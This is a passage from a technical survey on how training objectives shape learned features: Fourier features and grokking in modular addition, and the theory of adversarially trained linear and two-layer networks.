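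Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, report that weight decay reduces sharpness, but at a different stage of training. During gradient descent, the largest curvature normally rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. Weight decay slowed this rise in every architecture they tried. In fully connected networks, enough decay also lowered the final level, to about 80 in one case where the usual formula predicts almost 100. In convolutional networks, it mainly damped the oscillations around the usual level. The two findings are compatible because Granziol compared networks at the end of training, when unpenalised weights have had time to grow and flatten the loss. Low curvature in a finished network may therefore indicate that its weights were not penalised.

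## Modular addition: features derived from the penalty and checked in trained networks

Modular addition is the clearest case in which a network's features follow from its training objective. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and keep the remainder after division by $p$, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 8 + 6 gives 2. Each number has its own input unit and each remainder is a separate label, so the encoding does not show that 5 comes after 4. The network could store the addition table as unrelated facts.

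### The algorithm in the trained weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. (A transformer is the architecture behind language models, and uses attention to move information between positions in its input.) They then worked out from the weights how it adds. The first layer turns each number $a$ into $\cos(2\pi ka/p)$ and $\sin(2\pi ka/p)$, which places the numbers around a circle. The frequency $k$ is the number of times the circle goes round as $a$ runs from 0 to $p$. The attention and ReLU layers then multiply these values and combine them using identities such as

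$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B .$$

The last layer scores each candidate answer $c$ by summing $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$ over several frequencies $k$. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

One frequency would be enough to rank the correct answer first, but the margin would be small. Modulo 113, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.9985. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because no wrong answer is near the peak of all five waves.

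Several checks support this description. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies from the scores, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions the last layer uses to read those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. A single frequency also explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 hidden neurons.

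### Deriving the features from the margin

These measurements show what the network computes, but they do not explain why training arrived at cosines. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derive the cosines from the largest-margin problem, to which a weak penalty leads in a homogeneous network. They study a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU. For the pair $(a,b)$, it gives answer $c$ the score

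$$N_c(a,b)=\sum_j \big(u_j(a)+v_j(b)\big)^2\,w_j(c),$$

where $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the input weights of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ its output weights. The training set is the whole addition table.

Such a network can also fit the table without cosines. Morwani and colleagues construct one that gives each pair two neurons of its own, which together raise the score of the correct answer for that pair and cancel on all the others. Modulo 71, this takes 10,082 neurons. Since fitting the data does not require cosines, the derivation has to show that they give a larger margin.

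#### Replacing the minimum with an average

The margin is difficult to maximise directly because it is a minimum over all examples and all wrong answers. Morwani and colleagues therefore start by maximising the average lead of the correct answer, weighting every pair and every wrong answer equally because the task treats all pairs alike. The largest possible average is an upper limit on the margin, since a minimum can never exceed an average. It is also much easier to find, because the average lead is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons.

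#### The best single neuron

Any list of $p$ numbers is a constant plus cosine waves of frequencies 1 to $(p-1)/2$, and the discrete Fourier transform gives the size and phase of each wave. Write $\hat u(k)$, $\hat v(k)$ and $\hat w(k)$ for the transforms of one neuron's weights. The neuron's contribution to the average lead is then

$$\frac{2}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_{k\neq 0}\hat u(k)\,\hat v(k)\,\hat w(-k).$$

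Squaring $u(a)+v(b)$ produces $u(a)^2$, $v(b)^2$ and $2u(a)v(b)$. The two squares contribute nothing to the average because each depends on only one input. The product contributes only at frequencies that all three sets of weights share.

Each term in the sum is a product of three amplitudes, but the limit on the neuron's size applies to their squares, so a neuron contributes less when it spreads its energy over several frequencies. If it divides its energy equally between two frequencies, each amplitude falls to 71% and each product of three falls to 35%. The two products together come to 71% of what the neuron would contribute with a single frequency. With three frequencies, the figure is 58%. The best neuron therefore has a single frequency, equal amplitudes in $u$, $v$ and $w$, and phases that satisfy $\theta_u+\theta_v=\theta_w$. The preference for low rank in deep linear networks has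 a similar cause, since it also begins when the output is a product of three factors.

#### Combining the neurons

The average is only an upper limit, so the proof still needs a network that reaches it on every example. The cosine of $a+b-c$ expands into four products of three waves, and two neurons can compute each product. For instance,

$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2\cos C-(\cos A-\cos B)^2\cos C=4\cos A\cos B\cos C .$$

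Eight neurons therefore produce $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$ for one frequency. Adding up all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies with equal weight gives the correct answer a score of $(p-1)/2$ and every wrong answer a score of $-\tfrac12$. All pairs have the same lead and all wrong answers tie, so the minimum lead equals the average and the network reaches the upper limit.

The same reasoning applies to every other largest-margin network of this kind. A neuron with more than one frequency would pull the average below the limit, so each neuron has only one. Every pair must also have the same lead, so the scores form a single spike at $c=a+b$ on top of a level that does not depend on $c$. A spike contains every frequency in equal amounts, and each neuron supplies only one, so the network needs at least one neuron for each frequency.

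For $p=71$ there are 35 frequencies, and the theorem needs a width of at least $4(p-1)=280$. The largest margin is

$$\gamma^*=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{27}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}\approx 0.00046 .$$

The number is small because the whole network has been scaled to size 1, and it is useful mainly for comparison. The network that memorises the table, scaled to the same size, has a margin of about 0.000076, one sixth of the maximum.

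### Why the penalty is not ordinary weight decay

The theorem measures the network's size by its $L_{2,3}$ norm, $\big(\sum_j n_j^3\big)^{1/3}$, where $n_j$ is the length of the vector of all neuron $j$'s weights. Ordinary weight decay penalises $\sum_j n_j^2$ instead. A neuron that squares its input multiplies three weights, so doubling all its weights makes its output eight times as large. Its term in the cubic sum, $n_j^3$, also grows eightfold, so one neuron of length 2 adds as much to that sum as eight neurons of length 1 that together produce the same output. In the squared sum, the single neuron adds 4 and the eight add 8, so weight decay favours a few large neurons.

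The proof has to spread the weights over all the frequencies without reducing the margin, and it depends on the cubic norm to do this. Morwani and colleagues note that their method can find the best neuron sizes under other norms, but that it can then no longer freely combine neurons to give every example the same lead. In training, the cubic penalty shrinks each neuron at a proportional rate that doubles when the neuron's length doubles, whereas ordinary weight decay shrinks all neurons at the same proportional rate.

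For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, output grows with the square of a neuron's length, so the matching norm is the ordinary $L_2$ norm. The mismatch between penalty and network is therefore specific to squared activations. But the Fourier calculation relies on the squaring, so the theorem cannot be used to determine which features a ReLU network should have.

### Comparing the prediction with training

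Morwani and colleagues trained both kinds of network on addition modulo 71, with 500 hidden neurons, 40,000 steps of gradient descent and a penalty coefficient of 0.0001. They doubled the learning rate ten times during training, from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradient becomes tiny once the network fits the data. For each neuron, they measured the share of its input weights' energy at its strongest frequency.

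| Network | Penalty | Concentration at one frequency | Frequencies in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem, modulo 71 | $L_{2,3}$ | exactly 1 | all 35 |
| Squared activations, modulo 71 | $L_{2,3}$ | almost exactly 1 | all 35, about evenly |
| ReLU, modulo 71 | $L_2$ | about 0.9 | about evenly spread |
| Transformer of Nanda and colleagues, modulo 113 | AdamW decay | over 85% of variance in 433 of 512 neurons | 5 of 56 |

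The squared network matches the theorem closely, and its margin approached the predicted maximum, although gradient descent could have stopped at a worse solution. The ReLU network matches only approximately. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that single-frequency neurons with random phases can also do modular addition in a ReLU network, with a probability of error that goes to zero as the width grows. These features are therefore sufficient for ReLU, but not necessarily optimal.

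Later experiments found the same pattern in other two-layer networks. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each of the 512 neurons settled on a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 available frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports nearly equal numbers of neurons at each frequency on a generalised version of the task, again after training on every pair.

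The transformer is the exception, since it used 5 of its 56 frequencies where the theorem would require all of them. Unlike the theorem's network, it had attention and ReLU units, saw only 30% of the input pairs in training, and was trained with AdamW, which does not minimise a squared penalty. The ordinary $L_2$ penalty cannot be the whole reason, because the ReLU network in the table also had one and still used the frequencies about evenly. The learning rule seems to matter too. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), changing the learning rule made networks trained modulo 31 depend on more frequencies. With both rules, a sum of cosines fitted to the network's scores on the training pairs classified every held-out pair correctly. The use of cosines thus appears more stable than the number used.

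Width also matters. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron trained on the whole addition table without weight decay need not settle on one frequency. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a much larger width of $4(p-1)$, but it does mean that an analyst cannot expect single-frequency neurons merely because the task is modular addition.

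#### Parities and groups

Morwani and colleagues apply the same method to two other tasks. In sparse parity, the inputs are $n$ numbers equal to 1 or $-1$, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. With activations $x^k$ and a matching penalty, every neuron in a largest-margin network gives the irrelevant inputs zero weight and the $k$ relevant ones weights of equal size. A network with 40 neurons, trained on parities of 4 inputs out of 10, learned weights of this form and approached the predicted margin.

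The other task is to compose two elements of a finite group, such as two ways of shuffling five cards. Irreducible representations, which describe the group's elements as matrices that cannot be split into smaller blocks, take the place of frequencies. Each neuron in a largest-margin network uses one representation, and the network uses all of them except the trivial one, if the group meets a condition that holds for shuffles of up to five objects. The trained networks showed the same pattern. For groups that don't meet the condition, a largest-margin network may contain only some of the representations.

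### One task, several algorithms

Networks with cosine features can still add in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to weight all positions equally. Both networks placed the numbers on circles but combined them differently.

The network with ordinary attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, which is the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found. It adds the two angles by multiplying their sines and cosines, a step for which it can use attention. The network with fixed attention used the Pizza, which begins by taking the midpoint between the two points on the circle. If the points have angles $A$ and $B$, the midpoint is

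$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{A-B}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{A+B}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{A+B}{2}\Big).$$

The midpoint has the sum in its direction, but at half the angle. Absolute values can double the angle, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The score for answer $c$ is then approximately

$$\big|\cos\!\big(\pi k(a-b)/p\big)\big|\;\cos\!\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p\big).$$

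The extra factor at the front shows which algorithm a network is using, because the Clock's score does not depend on $a-b$. It also makes the Pizza unreliable for some pairs. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor still falls below 0.03 for the worst pairs. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left in its embedding and 91.4% with three.

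The two networks differed clearly on these measurements. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They then varied the strength of attention continuously across many training runs. Networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some intermediate networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

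The margin argument can exclude some of these solutions, but only in the kind of network it covers. In a largest-margin network with squared activations, every input pair $(a, b)$ has the same lead, so if the lead varies with $a-b$, the network does not have the largest margin. No corresponding theorem covers the transformers, where the Pizza solution is common.

Circles are not universal either. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, 34.31% of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings. The proportions were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% for transformers with two, three and four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind these arrangements for future work. An analyst who knew only that a transformer had learned modular addition perfectly would therefore usually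 be wrong to predict a circle.

### Grokking and weight decay

Morwani and colleagues use the whole addition table in their derivation, so it has no held-out pairs and does not describe the order in which a network learns. When a network trains on only part of the table, it often memorises the training pairs long before it can add new ones. Researchers call this late generalisation "grokking". In Nanda and colleagues' main experiment, training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data and then rose to nearly 100%.

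The researchers used the five frequencies to track what happened during the delay. At each stage of training they measured how well the network would do with only those frequencies in its scores, and how well it would do on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised and the frequencies played no part. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the frequencies hurt performance on the training pairs more and more, while both the training loss and the test loss stayed flat. The cosine circuit was forming alongside the memorised answers. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes the memorised part disappeared, and the sudden drop in test loss came only then. The total squared weight fell throughout the last two periods, more sharply in the second.

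This happens because the cosine circuit produces the same scores with smaller weights. Once the network fits the training pairs, the loss has little effect on which solution it uses, and weight decay gradually shifts it towards the one with smaller weights. The difference in size can be calculated for the two networks with squared activations from the derivation. The memorising network needs two neurons for every training pair, so its norm grows with the amount of data, while the cosine network's norm stays the same. With 30% of the table modulo 71, the memorising network needs about 1.2 times the $L_{2,3}$ norm of the cosine network to give every training pair the same lead. With the whole table, it needs 1.8 times the norm. Below about 17% of the table, the memorising network has the smaller norm.

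Barez and colleagues describe a theory by Varma and colleagues (2023) based on the same comparison. It predicted that a network that had already generalised would stop generalising after further training on a much smaller set of examples, and that some networks would generalise late and only partly. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

Experiments that vary the weight decay provide further evidence. Nanda and colleagues found that reducing it delayed grokking considerably, and that grokking did not happen without weight decay or another form of regularisation. According to *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026), Power and colleagues, who first reported grokking in 2022, found weight decay the most effective way to induce it. The delay also disappears with enough training data, and Barez and colleagues report that controlling the size of the initial weights can induce or eliminate grokking.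 Nanda and colleagues also cite work arguing that an instability in adaptive optimisers can produce grokking without any explicit penalty. Weight decay is the best-supported cause in these networks, but probably not the only possible one.

#### The error that weight decay leaves behind

The cost comparison explains why the cosine solution wins in the end, but it does not explain how a network that already fits its data goes on learning features. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, propose that weight decay supplies the signal. A penalty keeps a network slightly short of its targets, just as it left the product in the two-weight network $\lambda$ below 6. They prove that in a homogeneous network trained with squared loss, the shortfall is greatest for the parts of the target that the current features represent poorly. If the features stay fixed, the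 fraction of a component that remains unlearned is

$$\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda+D\lambda},$$

where $D$ is the power by which the output grows when all the weights grow, $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay (scaled to match the loss), and $\Lambda$ measures how readily changes in the weights move the output in that direction. With $D=2$ and $\lambda=0.01$, a component with $\Lambda=1$ is 2% short and a component with $\Lambda=0.02$ is 50% short.

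In modular addition, the remaining error continues to strengthen the matching cosine features, which raises $\Lambda$ and reduces the error, while weight decay lowers $\Lambda$. The features grow over a number of updates proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so halving either $\eta$ or $\lambda$ should double the number of updates needed. The theory also predicts that too much decay stops the features from growing enough to generalise, and that even more prevents the network from fitting the training data.

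Pracher and colleagues tested this by training ReLU networks on addition modulo 23 over an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and decay values. Among the runs that generalised, the time at which test accuracy began to rise followed the predicted scaling, and the failures at high decay occurred where the theory predicts. A one-block transformer, which is not homogeneous, behaved similarly on a smaller grid. In a separate network trained on addition modulo 97, periodic structure kept developing after training accuracy levelled off.

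The timing alone is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism because, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge, models with fixed features, including ridge regression, can show the same $1/(\eta\lambda)$ delay. They also fitted constants in their boundary curves to the observed boundaries instead of measuring them inside the networks. Their theory follows one frequency at a time and assumes without proof that correcting the error strengthens the corresponding feature. The observed growth of periodic structure supports the mechanism more directly, because a model with fixed features would not show it.

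#### Features that change while the loss is flat

Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy instead of squared loss. Cross-entropy depends on confidence as well as correctness, so it can level off above zero even when every training answer is right. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) followed 20 ReLU networks learning addition modulo 31 from update 4,500 to update 12,000, a period they had fixed before the runs. All 20 networks classified every training pair correctly throughout, and their training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

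The hidden features were changing during this time. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that the share of hidden activity that depends only on $a+b$ rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even the largest-margin network of Morwani and colleagues would reach only 0.4 on this measure, because squaring the sum of two waves also produces terms in $a-b$, $2a$ and $2b$. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new output layer to the hidden features at each stage, using only the training pairs. This new layer reached 90% on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did, so the hidden layer had usable features well before the network's own output layer made good use of them.

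These networks were trained with an unusual optimiser. Apart from the decay, each update has a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving at full speed when the loss is flat, whereas plain gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient shrinks. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that features can improve while the loss stays nearly constant, but their proof covers only starting weights they constructed for the purpose. They do not prove that training from random weights reaches such a state, although all 20 of their randomly started networks behaved in the same way.

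## What adversarial training selects: the theorems

For a linear classifier, adversarial training acts much like a penalty on the weights. The kind of attack determines which weights it discourages.

### How much an attack lowers the margin

Suppose a classifier gives the input $x$ the score $w\cdot x$, so that an example with label $y$ has a lead of $y\,w\cdot x$. If an attack may move each coordinate of $x$ by up to $\epsilon$, it lowers the lead most by moving every coordinate the full distance in whichever direction hurts. A weight of 3 then loses $3\epsilon$, and so does a weight of $-3$, so the lead falls by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For an attack with a limit on its $L_p$ norm, the general formula is

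$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\;=\;y\,w\cdot x-\epsilon\,\|w\|_{p^*},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p^*}=1 .$$

The norm $\|w\|_{p^*}$ is the dual of the attack's norm. If the attack has a separate limit on each coordinate ($p=\infty$), the dual is the $L_1$ norm, and if it has a limit on its total length ($p=2$), the dual is the $L_2$ norm. Unlike an ordinary penalty, the extra term is inside the loss, so a classifier that withstands the attack on every training example can still drive the loss towards zero by growing its weights.

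For example, suppose each input has one strong coordinate, equal to the label, and 100 weak coordinates, each equal to 0.1 times the label. Without an attack during training, gradient descent approaches the $L_2$ maximum-margin direction, with weight 1 on the strong coordinate and 0.1 on each weak one. The lead is $1+100\times 0.1\times 0.1=2$, and half of it comes from the weak coordinates. The absolute weights sum to 11, so an attack of 0.2 per coordinate lowers the lead by 2.2, to $-0.2$, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

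Under attack, a positive weight on a coordinate of size $s$ contributes $s-\epsilon$ per unit of weight instead of $s$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, each weak coordinate contributes $0.1-0.2=-0.1$, so any positive weight on it lowers the lead. A negative weight lowers the lead more, by 0.1 per unit on the clean input and another 0.2 from the attack. Training against this attack therefore sets all 100 weak weights to zero. With $\epsilon=0.05$, each weak coordinate contributes 0.05 per unit of weight, so the weak coordinates keep some weight.

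| Radius in training | Strong weight, weak weight | Share of the robust margin from weak coordinates | Attack needed to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.1 | 50% | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 22% | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 1, 0 | 0% | 1 |

The robust margin is the lead that remains under the training attack, with the weights scaled to length 1. Once the attack radius exceeds 0.1, the weak coordinates get zero weight, even if there are a million of them and together they predict the label perfectly.

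An attack with a limit on its total length does not change the best direction, because it lowers the lead by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, which is the same for all weight vectors of the same length. Whether adversarial training changes the solution of a linear classifier thus depends on how the attack's norm compares with the norm the optimiser already favours.

### Where gradient descent ends up

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that training reaches these solutions. They assume that a linear classifier can separate the data, that the loss is exponential, and that the radius is smaller than the largest margin measured in the attack's norm (1 in the example). The direction of the weights then converges to the solution of

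$$\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\ y_i\,w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i).$$

The same direction minimises $\|w\|_2+c\,\|w\|_{p^*}$ among weights that give every clean example a lead of at least 1, where $c$ grows with $\epsilon$. The $L_2$ term comes from gradient descent and the dual norm from the attack. Adversarial training converges as slowly as ordinary training.

When the attack is bounded in $L_2$ length, adversarial training converges to the same weight direction as ordinary training, but it can do so much faster. If the radius is just below the largest margin, the error in direction falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, compared with $1/\log T$ in ordinary training. The attack cancels most of the lead, which keeps the loss high and the weights growing, while the part of the weight vector outside the limiting direction stays bounded. Choosing such a radius requires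 knowing the largest margin before training. Li, Fang and colleagues saw the speed-up on a toy set of four points, with a radius at 95% of the margin.

A related theorem covers homogeneous networks. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, restate a result of Lyu and Zhu (2022): if adversarial training drives the loss to zero, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of

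$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\ y_iN_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\ \ge 1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

The theorem also requires that scaling up the weights does not change the worst perturbation. The problem is the largest-margin problem from the section on penalties, with each example replaced by its worst perturbation. The weights are then a sum of gradients at the attacked inputs instead of the clean ones. In the linear example with $\epsilon=0.05$, the attack turns an example with label $+1$ into $(0.95,\,0.05,\dots,0.05)$, and the weights have these same values. To trace an adversarially trained network back to its data, an analyst would therefore need the perturbed examples.

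### Standard training can miss a robust network

In the linear example, ordinary training produced a fragile classifier although a robust one fitted the data equally well. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) and Frei and colleagues (2023) proved that the same can happen in two-layer ReLU networks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir assume that the training points are nearly orthogonal, while Frei and colleagues assume that they form clusters with nearly orthogonal centres. In both settings, every KKT point of the ordinary largest-margin problem gives a network that small perturbations can fool, although a much more robust two-layer network exists.

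#### Feature averaging

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) identify the weights that make such a network fragile. In their data model, the inputs form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, with exactly orthogonal centres. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and training uses only the class labels. They prove that gradient descent gives all the hidden neurons for a class nearly the same weights, proportional to the sum of that class's cluster centres. The network classifies almost all clean inputs correctly but does not learn to distinguish the clusters within a class.

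This makes the network fragile. Suppose the centres have length 1 and each class has 50 clusters. For an input at a positive centre, the positive neurons read 1 and the negative neurons read 0. Lowering the input by 0.01 along each of the 50 positive centres and raising it by 0.01 along each of the 50 negative ones brings both readings to 0.5, so the positive class no longer leads. Since the 100 changes are at right angles to each other, their total length is only $0.01\times\sqrt{100}=0.1$. With $k$ clusters in total, the network fails at a distance of about $1/\sqrt k$, while the boundary could lie as far as 0.71 from each centre, half the distance between two centres.

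A network with a separate ReLU neuron for each cluster would still be vulnerable to an attack of length 0.14, because small increases along all 50 negative centres would add up. The robust networks in this literature also suppress small responses, for instance with a negative bias that keeps a neuron off until the input has a large enough component along that neuron's own centre.

Weight decay doesn't discourage averaging either. By the strength measure from the section on penalties, one neuron that gives a score of 1 to all 50 positive centres has a strength of $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.1$, whereas 50 separate neurons have a total strength of 50. Merging neurons made a network smaller and simpler in that section, but in this case it also makes the network easier to attack.

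The proof requires far more dimensions than clusters ($d$ at least of order $k^{10}$), very small initial weights and a fixed output layer. Taken literally, this bound would require about ten billion dimensions for ten clusters, but Li, Pan and colleagues observed the same averaging with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. Unlike the earlier results, their theorem applies after a finite number of steps and doesn't require training to approach a KKT point.

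#### Finer labels

The same training procedure finds a robust solution if the labels identify each input's cluster instead of its class. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that each neuron then aligns with a single centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class gives a classifier for positive and negative inputs. This classifier withstands attacks of size up to a constant fraction of the distance between centres, which is optimal up to a constant factor. The softmax that turns scores into probabilities suppresses small readings, as the bias does in the robust ReLU network.

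Training on cluster labels does not by itself guarantee this outcome. In one counterexample, a network scores each cluster using that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. It also predicts the cluster labels almost perfectly but is about as fragile as the averaging network. The implicit bias of gradient descent keeps training from reaching this solution. An analyst therefore needs to know both the training labels and the optimiser to predict which features such a network has.

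#### A different activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two class labels but change the activation. Their neurons compute $[\max(0,\,w\cdot x)]^p/\|w\|^{p-1}$, which is an ordinary ReLU when $p=1$. With a larger $p$, a neuron responds much less to inputs that are poorly aligned with its weight vector.

The change matters most early in training, when the weights are tiny and the neurons mainly rotate. Each example that activates a neuron pulls it in proportion to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between them. With $p=1$, they all pull equally, so the neuron turns towards their average. With $p=3$, if a neuron has a cosine of 0.3 with one centre and 0.1 with another, the closer centre pulls nine times as hard, and its advantage grows as the neuron turns towards it.

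Min and Vidal prove that a classifier built from the class averages fails under an attack of length about $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of clusters. A classifier built from the individual cluster centres with $p\ge2$ withstands attacks of length up to almost 0.71. In the 100-cluster example, the attack of length 0.1 would leave the second classifier with a score of about 0.97 out of 1 for $p=3$, because cubing makes the small readings negligible.

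However, they constructed both classifiers by hand and only conjectured that training reaches them. Li, Pan and colleagues later proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLU in a slightly different setting, with the output layer fixed. For $p\ge3$, the evidence is experiments and a partial proof that covers the early phase of training with one training point at each centre. In one experiment with ten clusters, the dominant neurons aligned with the two class averages when $p=1$ and with all ten cluster centres when $p=3$. A higher $p$ also made networks more robust at telling odd from even handwritten digits, but their neurons did not learn individual digits, so the proposed mechanism may not explain that gain in robustness.

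### What adversarial training does to the features

These fixes change the labels or the architecture. Two theories describe how adversarial training itself can make the features of a two-layer network robust, and they differ on how much of the original features this training preserves.

#### Removing small dense mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that ordinary training already finds mostly robust features but contaminates each one slightly, and that adversarial training removes the contamination. In their data model, each input combines a few directions from a dictionary of $d$ orthogonal directions, plus noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the input's coefficients on all $d$ directions, and every direction has a similar influence on it.

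In "Feature Purification", Allen-Zhu and Li prove that after ordinary training many neurons have a large weight on a single dictionary direction and very small weights on nearly all the others. They call the combination of these small weights a dense mixture. It arises because each gradient step adds to a neuron's weights whatever correlates with the label on average, and every dictionary direction correlates with it a little.

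Suppose a neuron has weight 1 on its own direction and 0.01 on each of 10,000 others. A clean input that contains 25 of these others, each at strength 0.2, changes the neuron's reading by at most $25\times0.01\times0.2=0.05$, and usually by much less because the signs differ. An attack can move the input by 0.002 along all 10,000 directions at once. This perturbation has length 0.2 but changes the reading by $10{,}000\times0.01\times0.002=0.2$, as much as the neuron's own feature would at strength 0.2. The small weights therefore have little effect on clean data, and removing them reduces clean accuracy only slightly.

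The theorem holds with unlimited training examples, very long training and a penalty that includes weight decay, so more data does not help. The mixture also depends on the data and not on the random initialisation, so the same perturbation works on networks that were trained separately. This is one explanation for why attacks often transfer between networks.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training makes the network robust to every perturbation within the radius, even if training uses only a simple attack based on one gradient. The weight vectors hardly turn, and the cosine between a neuron's weights before and after adversarial training approaches 1 as $d$ grows. They also prove that no linear classifier or low-degree polynomial can be robust on this data, even when a linear classifier separates the clean inputs. With $k$ active directions per input, perturbations of size about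 $1/\sqrt d$ can fool a linear classifier, while a network that ignores small readings can withstand perturbations of size close to $1/\sqrt k$. For $d=10{,}000$ and $k=25$, these sizes are about 0.01 and 0.2.

The proof depends heavily on the data model. The attack is strong because thousands of directions each affect the label a little, while each clean input contains only a few of them. If the label depended on only a few directions, the mixture would contain only those, since it weights each direction by its influence on the label. The proof also fixes the output weights, raises the biases by hand and starts adversarial training from a network that has finished ordinary training. This starting point allows a comparison of each neuron before and after adversarial training, but most adversarial training in practice starts from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li expect such training to avoid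 the mixtures from the beginning.

#### Learning different features

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) describes a larger change. In its model, an image consists of patches, and each class has two separate features. The robust feature is strong but appears in only a few patches, like a cat's ears, while the non-robust feature is weak but appears in most patches, like the texture of the cat's fur. The attack is large enough to erase the non-robust feature from a patch but much too small to erase the robust one. A network could classify the clean images perfectly using either feature alone.

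They prove that ordinary training learns mainly the non-robust feature. Their activation grows as the cube of its input near zero. While the weights are small, the weight $A$ on the robust feature and the weight $B$ on the non-robust feature therefore grow at rates proportional to

$$A^2\sum_{\text{robust patches}}\alpha^3\qquad\text{and}\qquad B^2\sum_{\text{non-robust patches}}\beta^3,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the features in each patch. In a simulation, Li and Li used one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1, which gives sums of 8 and 15. Because growth speeds up as a weight gets larger, this difference is decisive. If both weights start equal and follow these rates, $A$ has only about doubled by the time $B$ takes off. The network then fits the training data, the gradient almost vanishes, and the robust feature stays small.

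Adversarial training begins the same way, because the attack in this model takes one step proportional to the network's gradient and so has little effect while the weights are small. When $B$ becomes large enough, the attack erases the non-robust feature from the training images and $B$ stops growing. The attack can remove at most a fraction $\epsilon/\alpha$ of the robust feature, so $A$ continues to grow and eventually dominates. The simulation used an attack radius of 1.2, which leaves at least 40% of the robust feature. For about 150 passes through the data, the network classified every clean image correctly and misclassified every attacked one, after which its robust accuracy began to rise.

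The result depends on the non-robust sum being larger. With a robust patch of strength 3 instead of 2, the robust sum would be 27 and the non-robust sum 15, so the same calculation would favour the robust feature without any attack. The proof also assumes orthogonal features, two layers and a one-step attack. Li and Li leave deeper networks and stronger, multi-step attacks to future work.

#### Comparing the two accounts

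The theories describe different data, so both can be true, but they predict different changes in the weights. If adversarial training only removes mixtures, a neuron's weights should point in almost the same direction before and after, and an analyst could reuse most of an interpretation of the original network. If it replaces one feature with another, the direction should change sharply and the old interpretation would fail. In the linear example, the cosine between the weights learned without an attack and with an attack of 0.2 is 0.71. Adversarial training keeps the strong feature but removes half of the original weight vector's squared length.

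### When the radius is too large

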